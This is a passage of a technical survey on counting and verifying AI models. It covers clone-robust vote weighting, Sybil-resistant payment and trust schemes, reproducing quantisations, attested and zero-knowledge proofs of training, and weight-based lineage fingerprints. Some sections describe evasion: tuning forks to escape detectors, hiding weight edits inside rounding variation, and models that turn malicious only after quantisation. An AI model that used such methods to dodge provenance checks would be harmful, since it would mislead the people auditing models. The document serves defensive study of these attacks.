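independent ones. With ρ = 0 this equals m, and with ρ = 1 it equals one. The formula is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and equal correlations, but it gives a rough answer for the hospitals. Their five models outweigh the two unrelated ones if the correlation among their errors is below 0.375. A lineage record shows that they share a parent, but somebody still has to measure or assume the correlation.

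To test the theory, Bara had a small language model read memos about 300 fictional companies and estimate their revenue. Software combined the estimates into a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time. When the software treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true figure in 94.0% of cases with one estimate, but in 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo. When it allowed for the shared memo, the range contained the true figure in 85.0% to 94.0% of cases. The two methods performed equally well with 16 estimates from 16 separate memos.

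The remaining shortfall arose largely because the model repeated its own reading errors, which had a correlation of about 0.72 between runs. Correcting for this correlation as well brought the figure to between 94.0% and 95.3%, although Bara chose this correction after seeing the simpler one fail. On these estimates, 32 reports on one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. All the reports came from one model, so the experiment did not measure the correlation between separate fine-tunes of a common base.

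A ledger of model lineage records only part of the dependence between models' answers, because models can also rely on the same evidence. Two copies of a model contribute more if they read different documents than if they read the same one, and two unrelated models can repeat the same errors if they both read the same document.

### Weights that resist duplication

Clone-robust weighting counts an item less the more closely it resembles others, instead of giving it a full vote or none. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) developed the method for combining benchmark results, where near-identical tests can dominate an average. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extended it to any collection of items with distances between them. The main example in the later paper is a news feed that a campaign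 floods with variations of one post, but the mathematics can also be applied to models.

A clone-robust rule divides a total weight of one among the items and meets these conditions:

- Every item receives some weight.
- Items in symmetrical positions receive equal weight.
- Nearby items receive similar weights, and a small change in the distances changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding near-copies of an item changes the weight of anything at distance α or more by at most a constant times the copies' distance from the original.

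The number α sets the distance beyond which the rule treats two items as unrelated. To compute the weights for a given radius r, the software links all items no farther than r apart. It puts two items in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items. It divides the total weight equally among the classes, then divides each class's share equally among its members. The final weights are the averages over every radius from 0 to α.

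Suppose that α is 1 in the contract vote, R is at distance 0 from B, Q is at distance 0.1 from both, and X and Y are each more than 1 from everything else. For radii below 0.1, there are four classes (B with R, then Q, X and Y), so B's family receives half the weight. For larger radii, Q joins B and R, and the family receives a third. The family's average weight is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.35, so "no" wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Adding ten more exact copies of B would not change this result.

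The hospitals do better under the same rule. If their five models are 0.5 apart, they form five separate classes at small radii and one class at large radii. Together they receive about 0.52 of the weight and narrowly win. But an attacker who can move five disguised forks of B 0.5 apart receives the same share. The protection therefore depends on a distance measure that is hard to increase without changing the models in a way that matters.

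Berriaud and colleagues prove that a campaign's total weight has a limit that does not depend on the number of copies. The limit is the weight that the original and its neighbours already had, plus a term that grows with the spread of the copies. This term is zero for exact copies, but it also grows with the square of the number of other items, so the guarantee is weak for looser variants. In their simulation, an attacker added 20 variants within 0.05α of one post to a feed of 26. The formula then allows the campaign a share of about 68, although no share can exceed 1. In the simulation, the campaign received only about as much weight as a few independent posts, compared with almost half the total weight under equal weighting.

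The rule also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable if the distance cannot separate coordinated from genuine agreement, which is also the obstacle in Bara's theorem. A distance based on verified ancestry, unlike one based on answers, would avoid penalising unrelated models that reach the same answer.

### Paying clusters instead of accounts

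Copies can multiply payments as well as votes. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies markets that pay people for training data, where a contributor can open several accounts. A standard way to divide the money is the Shapley value, which pays each contributor the average amount they add to the total value when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

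Suppose Ana's and Ben's datasets are worthless alone and worth 1 together. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. If Ana splits her data between two accounts so that all three accounts are necessary, each account receives 1/3, and Ana's total rises to 2/3. With k accounts she would receive k/(k + 1). This example proves that no payment rule can give every reported account its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody ever gains by using false names.

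Other ways of averaging can remove Ana's incentive. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every possible group of the other contributors. Ana receives 1/2 in total with one or two accounts and 3/8 with three. But Banzhaf payments need not add up to the total value, and rescaling them to do so can bring the incentive back.

Burnat and Davidson's quotient mechanism applies the Shapley value to clusters of data. Software links pieces of data that appear to be copies or variants and treats everything connected by a chain of links as one cluster. It replaces the duplicates with a standard representative, computes each cluster's value, and then divides the payment among the accounts in the cluster. Extra accounts earn exactly nothing, provided that the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and that the division within a cluster doesn't give an owner a larger share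 for using more names.

Dividing a cluster's payment equally among accounts breaks the second condition. If Ana and Ben share a cluster and Ana opens three accounts, she receives 3/4 of the payment instead of 1/2. When the conditions fail, Burnat and Davidson put an upper limit on the possible gain by adding up its sources: extra shares within clusters, copies that end up in clusters of their own, changes in the clusters' values, and errors in estimating those values.

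In their simulations with eight data providers, an attacker who spread duplicates across extra accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule. The quotient mechanism reduced this to 0.96. It gave no protection when the attacker split a dataset into three parts with nothing in common, because there were no similar examples to link. The attacker then earned 1.61 times the honest payment, compared with 1.60 without the mechanism. Disguised forks are more like the duplicates than the split dataset, since they share weights that a detector might recognise.

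False links can help an attacker more than missed links. At a simulated false-merge rate of 40%, with equal division within clusters, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest payment. With missed links alone, the attacker earned at most 1.13 times that payment. The defence worked at similarity thresholds of 0.90 and above for images, but for text it worked up to 0.90 and failed at 0.95.

Chains of links would cause particular trouble for models with several parents. If the software followed every parent link, Eagle2.5-8B alone would merge its parents' families, one from Google and one from Alibaba, into a single cluster. A hostile publisher could merge two rivals' families this way to make them share one payment. Burnat and Davidson mention a different rule, the Priority-Aware Shapley Value, for cases where reliable lineage is available and originals and derivatives should receive separate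 credit. This rule does not check whether publishers reported the lineage truthfully.

### The forks that a detector misses

All these rules need a way to recognise related models, and errors in doing so carry over into the count. Suppose one owner has 100 forks, and a detector catches each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It misses 10 on average, so if those it catches count as one model, the owner still has about 11 votes. The chance of catching all 100 is about 1 in 38,000.

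The number of forks that escape detection grows in proportion to the number made, so about 100 of 1,000 forks would escape. To miss fewer than one of 1,000 on average, the detector would have to catch more than 99.9%. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so an attacker can respond to a better detector by making more copies.

Independence is also a generous assumption. An attacker who can test disguises against the detector will find one that works and apply it to every fork, so all 100 may escape detection. Comparing the entries with one another as well as with known models is a partial remedy, because forks that no longer resemble B may still resemble each other, and the detector can group them.

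Charging a fee for each entry makes even an imperfect detector more effective. If the detector catches nine out of ten forks, each extra vote that gets through costs its owner ten entry fees on average.

### Fees, verified owners and limits on trust

Several defences limit what extra identities can achieve, without first determining whether the models behind them are copies. They differ in how well they withstand a wealthy attacker and in what they require of an honest newcomer.

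| Defence | Main assumption | Attacker with money | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per identity | An extra identity earns less than the fee | Buys identities while they remain profitable | Pays the same fee, perhaps with little income |
| Refundable stake | Someone detects and proves misconduct | Recovers the money if nobody notices | Has to lock up money |
| Verified principal | Identity and ownership checks are reliable | Has to recruit other people | Has to disclose an identity |
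| Limits on trust | The initial trusted members are honest | Has to buy or earn each unit of trust | Starts with little trust |

A fee works best when each additional identity earns less than the one before. In the Ana and Ben example, Ana's second account adds 1/6 to her income, the third adds 1/12 and the fourth adds 1/20. A fee of 0.07 per extra account would make her stop at three. A fee protects a vote less well, because the attacker needs only a majority and the prize may be large. If a decision is worth $1 million and an identity costs $100, 1,000 identities cost only a tenth of the prize. Raising the fee to $1,000 would remove the profit, but it would also keep out many hobbyists and researchers.

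A stake is a deposit that its owner loses for misconduct. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists such deposits and penalties among the incentives for agents. A system can also count votes in proportion to stake, so that ten forks sharing a deposit of 100 have no more votes than one model with the same deposit. But a rich attacker can then buy votes with a larger deposit, without making any forks. Xia and colleagues note that blockchains with elected, stake-backed validators, such as EOSIO, Steem and TRON, have known risks of hostile takeover.

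Another approach ties every agent to a verified principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this thin identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. They propose the A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Each action an A-corp takes would need a digital certificate that traces back to those owners.

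If each principal gets one vote, the person who entered B, Q and R has one vote, however much money he has. He can still pay other people to register forks for him, though recruiting a hundred people is slower and riskier than copying a file a hundred times. Like Douceur's certifying authority, the rule lets two owners of B each vote with the same model, and it gives only one vote to someone who has trained two unrelated models. It also excludes people who have good reasons to remain anonymous or who lack the required documents.

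*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a payment system for AI agents, limits the damage from duplicates without trying to identify anyone. It represents trust as a network in which each member extends a limited amount to others. An agent can pay a provider only if the paths of trust between them have enough unused capacity. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) reserves that capacity when the agent pays, so two simultaneous payments cannot use the same trust. The capacity becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or gives neutral feedback, but negative feedback destroys it.

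Suppose honest agents extend trust to an attacker's group through only two links, each with a capacity of 10. Any payment from the honest agents to the group must pass through these links, so no more than 20 units can be at risk at once. The attacker can create thousands of identities within the group and have them trust one another without limit, but the maximum at risk is still 20. Zhang and colleagues report that losses stayed within the calculated limit in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities.

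A new provider can still buy trust by paying a non-refundable fee to obtain an equal amount of capacity from a trusted founding member, as long as that member's budget allows it. An attacker who pays 1,000 units can therefore put another 1,000 at risk, which leaves little profit in immediate fraud. The attacker does better by waiting, because a satisfied buyer extends new trust equal to the payment. He can provide good service for months and then cheat everyone who has come to trust him. The limit on losses still applies, but it will have grown by then. Honest newcomers pay the same entry fee and begin with small sales.

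Malicious buyers could also destroy honest members' capacity with false complaints, so Zhang and colleagues limit the length of each path of trust. If a path can have at most four links, an attacker can destroy no more than three units of trust among honest members for each unit paid to those members. The guarantees depend on honest founding members, a secure blockchain and honest buyers who submit their feedback before a deadline. They apply to money, although Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SumUp, that limits the influence of votes in a similar way. None of these measures detects duplicated judgement. If many trusted providers run B and B has a hidden defect, they can all fail together.

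Zhu and Wang (2026) propose in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that forking a trusted agent should divide its budget or votes among the copies instead of giving each copy the full amount.

### What makes an agent unique?

Even with perfect records, it would be unclear what to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult agents built on other companies' models, and some shut down when their work is finished. The group could count as one agent because it serves one user, or as eighteen because each assistant has its own task and memory. Counting by weights would treat all eighteen, and every other household's copy of the same assistant, as one.

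Arbel and colleagues use the term thick identity for the problem of separating AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals. Their solution is the A-corp, which owns money and computing power, so the agents that manage it have an incentive to give control only to agents with the same goals. Poorly organised A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. This might give courts a stable entity to hold liable, but it would not solve the voting problem, because ten separate A-corps could all run B.

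No single definition seems likely to serve every purpose. A panel meant to find the truth should count independent evidence and errors, so two owners' copies of B should count as little more than one member. A free quota should probably depend on the principal, because otherwise anyone could get more by copying an agent. A reward for improving a model should depend on what each derivative adds, so two fine-tunes by the same person might each deserve payment. A registry that stores only one identity number per agent cannot support all three counts.

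Deciding how much a registry must disclose is also difficult. Bara asks for the weakest additional information that would let software combine reports almost as well as if it knew their complete history. Cryptographic proofs might let two companies show that their recorded sources do not overlap, without naming those sources, but such a proof would not cover sources missing from the record. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list agent identity standards among the gaps in current infrastructure. They add that no central authority governs all the agents in open environments, so it is unclear who could impose a common definition. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status.

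## Checking that a recorded derivation took place

Counting B, Q and R as one model depends on their lineage records being true, which a signature cannot guarantee. A checker can test whether Q came from B by repeating the derivation and comparing the results, by relying on trusted hardware that attests to the process, or by asking the maker for a proof of the training. These checks all need records or cooperation from the maker, unlike a fingerprint, which can be taken from the models alone.

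### Repeating a quantisation

Software developers already check published programs by compiling the source code again. If a program is reproducible, anyone who does this gets the published file, byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible. They asked whether users could check quantised models in the same way.

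Quantisation is a good candidate for checking by repetition because it involves no training. To check that model Q was quantised from model B, someone downloads B, runs the same quantisation software with the same settings and compares the hash of the result with Q's. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a popular file format for running quantised models on personal computers with the program llama.cpp.

They took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. In each, they examined the header of one representative file and the model card (the publisher's description). They looked for four things:

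- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the quantisation software;
- the calibration file, if the maker used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model runs on sample text;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings used to build the software.

No repository supplied all four, so a checker could not re-derive any of the 198 files from recorded inputs. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198, about 75%. This is a lenient count because it includes cases where the only public weights are those of the declared base model, which may be the parent of the model that the maker quantised. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the count falls to 111.

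No file passed, which reflects poor record-keeping more than any fault in the files. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could pass on its header alone. Nineteen model cards named the software release, but none described the full environment.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, all published by bartowski. The files were a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models, and bartowski had also released the full-precision weights, the calibration files and the software version. With these inputs and the software's standard presets, only one 8-bit file matched.

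Two settings were missing. One was the precision of each of the model's tensors (the separate arrays that hold its weights), which was needed because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard preset does. The other was a compiler setting that affects rounding. With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. The comparison covered the weights but not the descriptive metadata, where the software records local file paths.

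The eighth file came from an older software release, which adapts its calculations to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. Two 8-bit files also failed on Arm, each because of one tensor in which blocks of zeros had different bytes but the same values.

The header of the published file lists the precisions, so a persistent checker can recover them and guess the rest. Liu and Tsai conclude that at least three of the 198 representative files can be verified this way, but they did not measure how many more can.

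The calibration file is harder to replace. When one was recomputed from the same model and sample text, none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly, and quantising with the new file changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the original calibration file and include its hash in the record.

### Why rounding changes the bytes of Q

Quantisation software divides weights into blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight, so that the scale times the code is close to the original weight. The software chooses each scale by searching for the value that gives the smallest rounding error.

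The search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some builds of the software round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Others combine the two operations and round once, which is called floating-point contraction. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before adding c gives 0.01, while contraction gives 0.0088.

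Real computers keep more digits, but even a tiny difference can change which scale a build uses when two scales have almost equal errors. Suppose a block of B contains the weights 0.510 and 0.470. One build uses a scale of 0.0625 and stores the codes 8 and 8. Another uses 0.0640 and stores 8 and 7. Real competing scales are usually much closer together. Both builds were done honestly and both copies work, but their hashes differ.

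Liu and Tsai quantised a model with 1.5 billion weights in four formats on both an Arm machine and an x86 machine. With default settings, three of the four files differed between the machines. The 8-bit file matched because its format doesn't use the scale search. In the 4-bit file, about 0.22% of the weights differed. Turning contraction off made all four files identical, with no measurable loss of quality in the one format they tested for it. The developers of llama.cpp had not made this the default by September 2026.

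Because honest builds of the same model can differ, a dishonest maker can hide changes within that variation. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could move about two million of the model's weights by one quantisation step each without exceeding the variation between honest builds. Far smaller edits can change the model's behaviour. Liu and Tsai made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting one row of weights. None of their statistical tests flagged the edit, though an exact comparison would have caught it.

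Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor substitute. If m of a file's N blocks are altered and the checker re-derives k of them, the chance of finding at least one alteration is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from n, and the approximation holds when k is small compared with N. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding one of 100 altered blocks, the checker must re-derive about 800,000. If only one block is altered, the checker must re-derive 95% of the file.

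Full repetition is practical, since Liu and Tsai did all their quantisation on two ordinary computers. It also requires little trust, because one honest checker can expose a false claim. Checkers can record the result in a transparency log for people who don't want to repeat the work. But a match proves only that Q is a faithful copy of B. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and maliciously after quantisation, and repeating an honest quantisation of such a model reproduces the malicious copy exactly.

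### Repeating a training run

Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small rounding differences can accumulate. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite work that removes differences between hardware so separate machines can produce identical results.

Several companies could then run the same job and let a referee settle disagreements. If two companies start from A and report different weights for B, the referee searches for the first step at which their checkpoints differ. For a run of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 comparisons, since each one halves the range of steps left to search. The referee then repeats only the disputed step.

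This protects against false results as long as at least one of the companies is honest. It requires at least one extra training run, and every company needs the training data. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the need for an outside party who can rerun the training a limitation, because many developers keep their data and weights private.

### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave, the kind of trusted hardware that Atlas uses, isolates a job from the machine's owner and operating system. When B's maker starts a fine-tuning job in an enclave, the hardware hashes the loaded software. After the job, the enclave signs this hash along with the hashes of A, the dataset and B. A checker verifies the signature, confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware and compares the software's hash with that of approved training software. The checker doesn't need to see the data or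 repeat the training.

Measurements on Intel's main processors suggest that the overhead is modest. Spoczynski and colleagues report under 8% for Atlas and cite Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 with less than 10% overhead. Chrapek and colleagues tested two Intel technologies, one that isolates a single process and one that isolates a whole virtual machine.

Large models are trained on graphics processors, but these figures do not cover enclaves that include one. Xia and colleagues cite a system that avoids running the whole job in an enclave. During fine-tuning, the system records commitments to the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers. An enclave later recomputes a random sample of the blocks and compares the results. The system's developers report that the whole scheme slows training by 11% to 36%.

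The system also has to store the intermediate values, which take up 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples for a model with 14 billion weights. At that rate, a fine-tune on 100,000 examples would need roughly 9 to 15 terabytes. Because the enclave recomputes only a sample, the system is less likely to catch cheating that affects only a few blocks.

Enclaves shift trust from the model's maker to the hardware manufacturer. Someone who extracts a signing key or finds a flaw in the isolation can produce valid statements about training that never happened. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use) from their security claims. The approved software must also be correct, because an enclave attests to which program ran, not to whether that program works as documented.

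### Checkpoint transcripts

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an alternative that needs no special hardware. B's maker saves a training transcript, which contains checkpoints taken at regular intervals, the order of the training data and the settings. A checker picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If the first checkpoint is A and every checked interval passes, the transcript supports the claim that B came from A.

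Because of rounding differences, the checker has to accept any result within a set distance. This tolerance is the main weakness, because someone may be able to construct checkpoints that pass the test without doing the training. Xia and colleagues describe the guarantee as statistical rather than cryptographic. The method also reveals the data and intermediate weights to the checker, and a checker who tests only some of the intervals can miss a short period of dishonest training.

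A proof of training data covers what the model learned from as well as how its weights changed. The maker commits to the dataset and its order, usually with a hash, and the checker confirms that the training steps it repeats use exactly those examples. The checker can also test whether B predicts the declared examples unusually well. Liang and colleagues describe low prediction error on a text as the usual sign that a model has memorised it.

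Proving that the maker used no other data is much harder. Suppose B's maker fine-tuned A on a declared set of medical records and then, for a few steps, on text generated by a competitor's model. The declared records would pass the memorisation test, and a checker who doesn't know which other text to look for could miss the addition. Repeating every interval would expose the extra steps, but would require another full training run.

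### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The maker of model B could use one to prove that B was derived from model A using a particular dataset, while keeping the dataset and B's weights secret. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training or trusting a hardware manufacturer.

The maker first publishes a commitment to the weights and data, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The training calculation is then expressed as equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Most of these equations involve sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck method lets a checker verify a huge sum with very little work.

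Suppose the maker has committed to the function f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + xy and claims that its values at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 11. The check has three steps:

1. The maker adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, g(x) = 3 + 5x. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, picks a random number, say x = 4, and computes g(4) = 23.
2. The maker sends h(y) = f(4, y) = 9 + 5y. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 14 = 23, picks another random number, say y = 7, and computes h(7) = 44.
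3. The maker uses the commitment to prove that f(4, 7) is 44.

If the maker had claimed a sum of 12, he would have had to send a different line instead of g. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the random x, and he would have to send another false line in the next step. The final check against the commitment would reveal the false claim unless one of the random numbers was a point where the false and true lines meet. With a prime of about 254 bits, the chance of that is negligible. Each step halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 steps.

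For operations that are awkward to write as sums and products, the maker instead proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a public lookup table of correct pairs.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. LoRA trains only two small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts, so there are far fewer updates to prove. The proof covers the model's prediction, the calculation of the corrections and the adapter update.

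The tests covered six models with 3 to 13 billion weights and used one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving a single training step on one example took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for OPT-13B. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

Xia and colleagues retested the same software with inputs of different lengths. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one step took 45 seconds with 64 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and 327 seconds with 2,048. Checking the proof for 2,048 tokens took 47 seconds, far longer than Liao and colleagues had reported. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, proving a step took about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. The two studies share an author, so the second is not an independent replication.

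At 327 seconds per step, proving a 10,000-step fine-tune would take about 38 days on one graphics processor. The maker could save checkpoints and divide the steps among many processors, but the total computing time would be roughly the same. Training on several examples per step would increase that total.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster method that takes 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the adapter's size. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. The method combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported, so the result doesn't show that the method is faster for models as large as those in the LoRA tests above.

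Proving an update to all of a model's weights takes much more computation. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. They consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

Their own system lets a model's maker prove only how well the finished model predicts test texts, without revealing its weights. The maker commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the maker cannot adapt the model to them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long training lasted. The proof is not evidence of descent, because R's uploader could commit to the weights copied from B and pass.

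Zero-knowledge proofs also depend on how closely their equations match the actual training. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert models to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic. If B's maker trained with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the weights in the proof may differ slightly from the ones he published. Software can also fail to enforce the mathematics. Xia and colleagues found that in one version of a system for proving a model's outputs, they could change the weights and the proof still passed.

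The commitment to A's weights also differs from the file hash in A's log entry, so a checker has to establish that both refer to the same model. Anyone can do this if A is public, but if A is confidential, its owner needs to provide a further proof or attestation.

### Which derivations each method can cover today

| Derivation | Repetition | Trusted hardware | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
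| Quantisation | Exact for recent GGUF files with complete records | Useful where exact repetition fails | Not needed where repetition works |
| Small fine-tune | Possible with the data and controlled rounding | Working prototypes | Adapter steps on models of up to 13 billion weights |
| Large training run | Costs about as much as the original run | Requires attestation across many machines | Too expensive for every step |
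| Merge | Probably cheap and exact with complete records | Feasible for a single merge job | Possible in principle |
| Distillation | Can repeat the student's training on saved outputs | Has to cover both teacher and student | Has to cover both teacher and student |

Quantisation is the most practical case to check. Liu and Tsai suggest that methods that run on graphics processors, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may need attestation because it may not be possible to repeat them exactly.

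All three methods can check small fine-tunes, but only if the maker prepares before training starts. Someone who saved no data order, checkpoints or attestations cannot easily produce them later. For large training runs, anyone who cannot afford a second run still cannot check every step. This matters for R, whose uploader claims to have trained it from scratch. Proving that would require a record of the whole run from random starting weights, which many honest developers could not supply either.

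Merges have received less attention than fine-tunes, although they should be easier to check. A checker can average B and C using the recorded shares and compare the result with M. The calculation 0.6 × b + 0.4 × c has the same form as the one that causes trouble in quantisation, so the record should include the software version and its rounding settings. A zero-knowledge proof might also require fairly little computation. If the makers commit to the weights of B, C and M as polynomials, a checker can test the equation M = 0.6B + 0.4C at one random point, although the proof would also have to account for rounding. The systems that Xia and colleagues review were built for running or training models, not for merging them.

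Distillation is the hardest case because the checker needs evidence that the teacher produced the training data. Suppose a student learned from a million answers by a teacher, B, each 500 tokens long. Repeating the student's training would show that it learned from those answers, but not that B produced them. If B's maker had recorded the random choices and rounding settings, the checker could run B on the same prompts again and compare the answers, but this would require generating 500 million tokens.

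Proving the origin of the answers cryptographically would take far longer. The fastest peer-reviewed system that Xia and colleagues cite takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. At that rate, one machine would need about four years and nine months. They also cite a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. That speed would reduce the time to about 109 days, but the claim comes from the company's blog and has not been peer-reviewed.

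## Tests that read ancestry from a model's weights

R's uploader has no reason to help anyone check his claim that he trained R from scratch. But once he publishes R's weights, anyone can compare them with B's.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a trace

Two developers who train models from scratch with the same architecture and data still start from different random weights, so the weights at any given position in their finished models have almost nothing in common, even if the models behave alike. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

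The simplest measure of closeness treats each model's weights as one long list and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and unrelated lists have a cosine near 0. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to A and t times as long as A, the cosine is 1/√(1 + t²). A change 5% as long as A gives a cosine of 0.999.

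*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this cosine for several derivatives of Llama-2-7B. It was 0.998 for a fine-tuned finance model (5 million training tokens), 0.939 for a Chinese model (13 billion), 0.530 for CodeLlama-7B (500 billion) and 0.505 for the mathematics model Llemma-7B (700 billion). By the formula above, the finance model's change is about 6.5% as long as the original weight vector, and Llemma's is about 1.7 times as long.

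Even Llemma's score is far above the level for unrelated models. *modelDNA* reports a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

The comparison works only if the two models' weights line up. Zhang and colleagues found a cosine of 0 for six models made by structured pruning, which shrinks a model by removing whole parts of it. All six descend from Llama 2, but their weight matrices differ in dimensions from the parent's.

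### Standard-deviation curves and singular values

A coarser measurement summarises each layer by the standard deviation of its weights. For a layer with n weights w₁ to wₙ and mean w̄, this is

s = √(Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² / n).

Plotting s against depth gives a curve for each model, and the correlation between two curves measures their similarity. The curve changes little under ordinary fine-tuning and long continued training. The method's weakness is that unrelated models also have fairly similar curves. *modelDNA* takes the method from the analysis behind the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. That analysis found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs and above 0.9 for derived pairs.

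Singular values describe how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the rows doesn't change the singular values, but it would ruin a position-by-position comparison of the weights.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each matrix to its spectral energy, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where the σs are the singular values. The energy of the example matrix is √10. For each type of matrix, the method plots the energy across the layers and correlates the curves of two models, then averages the correlations over all the types. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, it was better than three earlier methods at telling apart independent models, different sizes within one series, and models with a shared base.

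This measurement is similar to the existing one based on standard deviations. For a matrix whose weights average close to zero, the spectral energy is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, and multiplying by a constant does not change a correlation. The improvement over standard-deviation curves therefore probably comes from the choice of matrices and how the scores are combined.

A test's result also has to fit the definition of descent. Chen and colleagues count it as a success that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B score higher than models from different companies. Cisco's Constitution defines two sizes within one family as independent, so using that score as proof of derivation would lead to a false accusation.

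For models with a shared base, Chen and colleagues use a finer measurement. They take the 256 directions that a matrix stretches most in each model as the columns of U_A and U_B. The singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. The score averages over the worst-aligned directions in the worst-aligned layers, so it reacts to small local changes. It was 0.976 after they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of an instruction dataset and 0.889 after they used the full dataset, while the older measurements stayed at 0.998 or above. A low score does not rule out descent, since Qwen3-4B and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.208.

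### Residual-branch products

A language model consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their input. In a simple block, one matrix, W_in, feeds a layer of hidden units, and another, W_out, turns the hidden units' values into the correction. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, ignore the nonlinear step between the two matrices and multiply them:

P = W_out W_in

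Each entry of P is a sum over all the hidden units, so their order makes no difference.

Training gives P a strong component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because independently trained models share this component, Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

E = P − (tr P / d) I

Here tr P is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. If P has rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), its diagonal averages −2, so E has rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1). The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' E matrices, averaged over the blocks. Subtracting the diagonal average reduced the similarity between independent small language models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

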